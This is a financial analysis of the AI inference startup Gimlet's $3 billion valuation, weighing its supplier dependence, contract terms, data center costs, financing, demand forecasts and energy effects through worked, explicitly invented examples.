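Gimlet's chip-industry investors, Arm and Samsung Ventures, somewhat weaken its claim to neutrality. An investor could encourage Gimlet to favor its products, and some investors have a right to information about the companies they back, so another chipmaker might hesitate to show Gimlet an unreleased design. Gimlet has not said what rights Arm and Samsung received, or whether it has rules to protect other suppliers' secrets.

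Neither Arm nor Samsung Ventures is likely to control what Gimlet buys. All 18 investors together bought about a tenth of the company if every tranche had the same price, so these two probably own only a few percent between them. Gimlet also works with several competing chipmakers, and neither Arm nor Samsung designed the accelerators in its published tests. The two investors' interests also differ. Samsung sells high-bandwidth memory for competing makers' GPUs, while Arm designs processors that could run an agent's tools alongside almost any accelerator.

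Gimlet's dependence on suppliers probably threatens its neutrality more than these stakes do. If Gimlet reached a hypothetical 300 megawatts in total, the planned 100 megawatts from Cerebras would be a third of its capacity. Gimlet would then have a strong reason to send work to those machines, even when another chip suited the work slightly better, because it would have to pay for them even if they sat idle.

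Cerebras also sells tokens directly to customers, including those Gimlet hopes to win. When chips are scarce, it could give priority to its own cloud or to a larger buyer such as OpenAI. It could also keep prices high enough to capture much of the extra money customers will pay for speed. Nvidia has similar power over GPU supply.

Gimlet's best protection is being able to switch chip suppliers. If its software can move a customer's model from Cerebras to d-Matrix or Groq 3 chips without a long rewrite, Gimlet can bargain with all three suppliers, and so can a customer who uses the software in its own data center. Nvidia and Cerebras have little reason to make either company easy to replace in their joint design. Gimlet has not published an example of moving a customer's running service from one SRAM-based chip to another, or said how long that would take.

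## What would have to be true for the company to be worth $3 billion?

Gimlet has to pay its suppliers whether or not its customers buy, so its value depends heavily on what they have promised. In September Asgar and colleagues wrote that since March Gimlet had added "billions in contracted revenue" and "gigawatts of datacenter pipeline," and was "quickly scaling to hundreds of megawatts in managed capacity." These are very different levels of commitment.

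### What the phrases commit anyone to

Contracted revenue is the firmest of the three because a customer has signed something, but how much the customer has committed to varies a great deal. A "take-or-pay" contract obliges the customer to pay for reserved capacity even if the capacity goes unused. Other contracts only set a price and an expected volume, or let the customer leave if the capacity arrives late.

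Gimlet Labs said in its press release that the contracts are for Gimlet Cloud, not for software in customers' own data centers. This seems to be a change of emphasis, because in the interview with Sekar and Lyons, the former Intel executive presented the cloud as the option for smaller customers "who cannot yet commit." Such customers don't sign contracts worth billions, so at least one large company has probably bought cloud capacity since the interview.

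The pipeline may not include any binding commitments. Ticong notes that Gimlet has not said how much of the pipeline is under development, and the press release does not mention it. The hundreds of megawatts are a target, and the word "managed" does not make clear who owns the machines.

The table shows how much several other missing facts matter, assuming the contracts are worth $2 billion, the least that "billions" can mean. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service, and gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue.

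| Undisclosed fact | Possible effect on $2 billion of contracts |
|---|---|
| Contract length | $667 million a year over three years, or $200 million a year over ten |
| Cancellation terms | If customers can leave after one year of five, only $400 million is firm |
| Largest customer's share | If one customer accounts for 80%, its departure removes $1.6 billion |
| Gross margin | Total gross profit of $600 million at 30%, or $1.6 billion at 80% |
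| Current revenue | Gimlet's last published figure, "eight-figure revenues," dates from October 2025 |

### What a megawatt costs

Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis of AI spending, give enough detail to estimate the cost of a new data center. They assume that an Nvidia Rubin GPU costs $80,500, including its share of the server, and draws 3 kilowatts. Cooling and other overhead add 20% to the power. One megawatt therefore supports

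1,000 kW ÷ (3 kW × 1.2) = about 278 GPUs,

which cost $22.4 million. The building adds $15 million and a new power supply $2.5 million, for a total of about $39.9 million per megawatt. At that price,

- $300 million ÷ $39.9 million = about 7.5 megawatts
- 100 megawatts × $39.9 million = about $4 billion.

The 100 megawatts that Gimlet plans to deploy with Cerebras would cost more than the company's $3 billion valuation. Two gigawatts, the minimum implied by the plural "gigawatts", would cost about $80 billion.

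These figures are rough. Cerebras machines are priced differently from Nvidia's, and Lee and Greenbaum say that buildings for the next generation of chips may cost as much as $20 million per megawatt, or even more. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the cost of Amazon's New Carlisle data center, which serves Anthropic, at $35 billion for about 1.1 gigawatts, or $32 million per megawatt. At that rate, the cost of 100 megawatts would come down to $3.2 billion. Amazon designs its own AI chips, which may explain part of the difference.

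### One contract, two businesses

Suppose customers agree to pay $2 billion over five years, or $400 million a year. In one version, customers run Gimlet's software on machines they already own, and Gimlet spends a fifth of the revenue on support. In the other, Gimlet owns 40 megawatts of data centers that bring in $10 million per megawatt each year. It spreads the cost of chips over five years and the cost of buildings and power supply over 20 years, and it pays $80 per megawatt-hour for electricity. Everything here is invented except the construction and chip costs, which come from the Goldman Sachs assumptions.

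| Yearly figures (invented example) | Software seller | Data center owner |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $400 million | $400 million |
| Chips | None | $179 million |
| Buildings and power supply | None | $35 million |
| Electricity | None | $28 million |
| Support, staff and maintenance | $80 million | $38 million |
| Gross profit | $320 million | $120 million |
| Gross margin | 80% | 30% |
| Money needed at the start | Little | $1.6 billion |

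Chips make up 64% of the owner's costs, close to the 70% that Gimlet's staff estimated for a typical neocloud.

A $3 billion valuation would be about 9 times the software seller's yearly gross profit and 25 times the owner's. If the owner borrowed 80% of the $1.6 billion at 9%, it would owe about $115 million in interest in the first year, leaving almost nothing for engineers, sales and taxes. The owner is also far more exposed to falling prices, because most of its costs are fixed. A 30% price cut would wipe out its gross profit, while the software seller would still make $200 million in gross profit.

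The owner's profit also depends on how long the chips stay useful. Lee and Greenbaum say estimates usually range from four to six years. If the chips last four years, the owner's gross profit falls to about $75 million, and if they last six, it rises to $150 million. Lee and Greenbaum point out that Nvidia's older A100 and H100 chips still rent for enough to suggest a life of at least five or six years. But a chip designed for fast decode has fewer possible second uses than those general-purpose GPUs, so its resale value is harder to predict.

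Gimlet could also rent machines from another company and resell the tokens. It would need much less capital, but the rent would have to cover the supplier's interest and profit, so Gimlet's margin would probably be thinner. Since the announced contracts are for the cloud, Gimlet's business is likely to be closer to the owner's or the reseller's than to the software seller's.

### Who could pay, and who would lose

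Gimlet doesn't have to pay for its data centers alone. Four other groups could share the cost, each with a different risk.

| Source of money | What it could cover | Who bears the loss if demand falls |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders | Most of the cost of the chips, with the chips and customer contracts as security | Gimlet's shareholders first, then the lenders if the chips sell for less than the debt |
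| Customers | Deposits, or chips of their own that Gimlet runs | The customers, up to the amount they have paid or promised |
| Landlords | The building, cooling and power supply | Gimlet until the lease ends, or the landlord if Gimlet goes bankrupt |
| Chip suppliers | Leases, delayed payment or an investment in Gimlet | The supplier, which may get chips back when few others want them |

If 100 megawatts cost $4 billion, a landlord might cover the $1.75 billion building and power supply, and lenders might provide 80% of the $2.24 billion for chips. That would leave about $450 million. If customers paid a tenth of a $2 billion contract in advance, Gimlet would have to find the remaining $250 million or so. The Series B could support 100 megawatts if other companies paid for about 94% of the project, but little of the round would be left for hiring. At 300 megawatts on the same terms, Gimlet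 would have to find about $750 million, two and a half times what it raised in the Series B, and would probably have to sell more shares.

Large cloud companies have a reason to let someone else carry these costs. In June Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. But Goldman Sachs economists cited in Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) found that the AI boom is raising borrowing costs for companies in general.

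Gimlet would be worst off if its own payment commitments outlasted its customers'. If it signed a ten-year lease to serve a five-year contract, it would have to find a new tenant for the last five years, and the building would have been designed for chips that might by then be out of date. Lee and Greenbaum report that some data centers designed less than two years ago may already be unable to power and cool the newest chips.

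### Is demand outrunning supply?

Gimlet supports its case with forecasts of AI spending, but the figures in its two announcements differ. The press release cites Goldman Sachs forecasts of $765 billion for 2026 and $7.6 trillion for 2026 to 2031. In the blog post, Asgar and colleagues write, without naming a source, that spending is "already close to $1T per year" and will total $7 trillion by 2030.

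The press release matches Lee and Greenbaum's baseline. They put spending in 2031 at $1.6 trillion, so their total through 2030 is about $6 trillion, $1 trillion less than the blog post's. The blog post may include earlier spending or use another forecast. Goldman has published several estimates for 2026. One, from its economists, exceeds $1 trillion but may count some spending twice. Another, reported by Axios, is about $600 billion, or 2% of GDP, and appears to cover only the United States.

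None of this is good evidence that customers will want the capacity. Lee and Greenbaum started with Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's sales and worked out how many buildings and power plants the chips would need. They call their analysis a framework, not a forecast, and did not try to predict how much AI people would use.

Token counts are more direct evidence. Asgar and colleagues say monthly token output grew sixfold in a year and cite projections of another 20-fold increase by 2030. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found faster growth in May. Token counts at Google and across all providers were each rising about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens was rising 3.4-fold. Epoch stresses that the demand figures are very uncertain, partly because they mix large and small models.

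More recent estimates of supply growth are higher for the work that interests Gimlet. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) combines chip sales with measured performance and finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

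Gimlet's projection looks modest beside these numbers. Growth of 20-fold over the four years from 2026 to 2030 is

20^(1/4) = about 2.1-fold a year.

If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year over the same period, it would rise 39-fold. For a shortage to last until 2030, demand would therefore have to grow faster than Gimlet's figure, or supply growth would have to slow sharply.

Talpade's chart for Cerebras, which draws on Goldman Sachs estimates, makes the shortage look larger. It shows inference demand growing 24-fold by 2030 and data center capacity only 2.2-fold. But each megawatt will produce more tokens as chips improve, and a rise of about 11-fold in output per megawatt would close the gap. Li estimates that agent capacity per unit of computing power rose almost 1.8-fold in a year. Four years at that rate would bring nearly a tenfold gain, without counting any improvement in computing power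 per watt. Progress may well slow, but the chart doesn't show that the industry needs mixed hardware to meet demand.

The evidence for a shortage is stronger for agents with long prompts. Epoch estimated that Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agents now account for most inference traffic. However, its benchmark shows that an agent can reuse more than 95% of its KV cache from one step to the next, which saves most of the work of processing the prompt, so the true gap between short and long prompts may be smaller.

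AI laboratories have plenty of money to spend on computing, at least for now. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. A contract worth $400 million a year would be about 1% of Anthropic's current annualized spending, so a single laboratory could easily account for all of Gimlet's contracted revenue.

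But somebody has to find enough useful work for all these machines. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. Those agents could easily work more hours than all US knowledge workers do now. The paper also identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main limit on chip production, which helps Gimlet's case because SRAM-based chips can add capacity while using little of that memory.

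### Power and permits

Operators have struggled to find sites with enough electricity. In October 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might have chips in storage because "I don't have warm shells to plug into," meaning buildings with power (quoted in Tunguz, *what if we run out of capacity*). In February 2026 Sundar Pichai of Alphabet named power, land and supply chains among the constraints on capacity.

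Data center space is also tight, but it may not stay that way. In Goldman Sachs Research's base case, occupancy peaks at about 93%. In its "AI Downside" scenario, occupancy falls to about 80% by the end of the decade, which would make it harder for operators to earn back their investment.

Permits are another obstacle, particularly where residents oppose a new data center. Lee and Greenbaum list permitting among the causes of project delays, along with queues for grid connections, a shortage of specialized workers and long waits for equipment.

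If few new sites get permission, the owners of existing ones have more reason to pay for Gimlet's software, which is meant to get more tokens from the same power. But Gimlet also needs sites for its own cloud, and local opposition or a slow grid connection could delay them. When a site is delayed, its owner may have to pay interest on the chips before any revenue arrives, and a customer may have the right to cancel.

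### Will customers keep paying for speed?

Gimlet plans to charge extra for its faster tokens, although its staff acknowledge that inference prices are falling. In the earlier example, charging 50% more for the output of the same 40 megawatts would raise the data center owner's gross profit from $120 million to $320 million, as much as the software seller earns. The valuation therefore depends heavily on how large this premium is and how long it lasts.

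There is little public evidence of how large the premium for fast inference is. Talpade calls demand for fast inference "insatiable" and includes a chart of the "speed premium," but the chart has no prices. OpenAI's purchase of more than $10 billion of Cerebras capacity and Nvidia's $20 billion deal with Groq are better evidence, because both companies committed money to fast chips. Neither deal shows how much more a customer will pay per token for speed.

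Prices for computing and for tokens have also moved in different directions. GPU rental rates were near the top of their range since 2022, according to Goldman Sachs data in Open's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet*. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that this is faster than for any other transformative technology. Both can happen at once because better models and software get more value from the same machine.

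Much depends on whether Gimlet's customers pay by the megawatt or by the token. Even at the slowest rate of price decline in Epoch's range, a service that costs $1 today would cost 11 cents in a year. A customer with a five-year fixed price per token would soon want to renegotiate or cancel. If the price followed the market, Gimlet would have to produce far more tokens from the same machines each year to keep its revenue steady. Payment by the megawatt would protect Gimlet from falling token prices, as long as the customer could not leave.

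### Would more tokens per kilowatt save electricity?

In its press release, Gimlet says its approach leads to "a smaller overall footprint and cost." That is true for a fixed amount of work. If a system produces five times as many tokens per kilowatt-hour, producing the same number of tokens takes 80% less electricity. But cheaper tokens encourage people to use more of them.

Economists measure this response as elasticity, *e*. If *e* is 1, a 10% price cut raises use by roughly 10%, and if it is 2, by roughly 20%. Suppose output per kilowatt-hour rises fivefold but the price falls only 2.9-fold, because the mixed hardware costs more, as in the earlier calculation of tokens per dollar. Then

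electricity use = 2.9^e ÷ 5,

compared with 1 before the change.

| Elasticity (*e*) | Tokens used, compared with before | Electricity used, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 0.59 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 1.7 |

Total electricity use rises only if *e* is above about 1.5, and nobody has a reliable estimate of *e* for AI. Lee and Greenbaum think that buyers currently respond to cheaper computing mostly by using more of it, but that this could change as companies watch their profit margins more closely. Epoch AI notes that efficiency makes new uses affordable. Asgar and colleagues cite a forecast that data centers' power use will triple between 2025 and 2030, from 18 gigawatts, despite better chips. That growth would be consistent with a strong response to lower prices, but models are also becoming more capable, which would raise demand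 even at a constant price.

While power is scarce, greater efficiency is unlikely to reduce total electricity use. An operator with a 100-megawatt connection and a queue of customers will use all 100 megawatts and sell the extra tokens. Gimlet's technology would save electricity only if it led someone to cancel or shrink another site. That becomes more likely once demand growth slows, which is also when Gimlet would find its extra capacity hardest to sell.

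### The case for and against the price

Both sides of the argument depend on how much revenue Gimlet can get from each megawatt. The table extends the data center example to 100 megawatts, again with 80% of the money borrowed at 9%. Both mixed systems use chips that cost twice as much per megawatt as ordinary GPUs. The stronger system produces five times as many tokens as GPUs running at the same speed and sells them at half the price, so it earns 2.5 times the revenue. The weaker one earns only 50% more revenue than the GPU cloud.

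| 100 megawatts, yearly (invented example) | GPU cloud | Strong mixed system | Weak mixed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,000 million | $2,500 million | $1,500 million |
| Direct costs | $700 million | $1,147 million | $1,147 million |
| Gross profit | $300 million | $1,353 million | $353 million |
| Interest | $287 million | $448 million | $448 million |
| Left for other costs and profit | $13 million | $905 million | −$95 million |

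The best argument for the price is that Gimlet may be able to build the strong system. To do so, it needs to reach only the bottom of its claimed 5-to-10-fold range, and it could then undercut its rivals while keeping a large profit. The $3 billion valuation would be little more than three times the annual surplus from one 100-megawatt project, and Gimlet plans several times that capacity. Customers have also signed contracts, which they probably wouldn't have done if their own tests had gone badly. If those contracts are long-term and take-or-pay, lenders could finance most of the construction, and the new investors may have bought their shares cheaply.

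The best argument against the valuation is that Gimlet could achieve a real technical gain and still lose money. If its chips cost twice as much, it would need about 60% more revenue per megawatt than an ordinary cloud to cover its direct costs and interest. Cerebras and Nvidia now sell a similar combination themselves, which could lower the premium customers pay for fast tokens just as Gimlet's machines arrive. Public tests have not shown a fivefold gain on the largest models, and the contracts may be short or easy to cancel. In that case, investors have paid a software company's price for a data center business with large debts, and they would lose their money before the lenders did.
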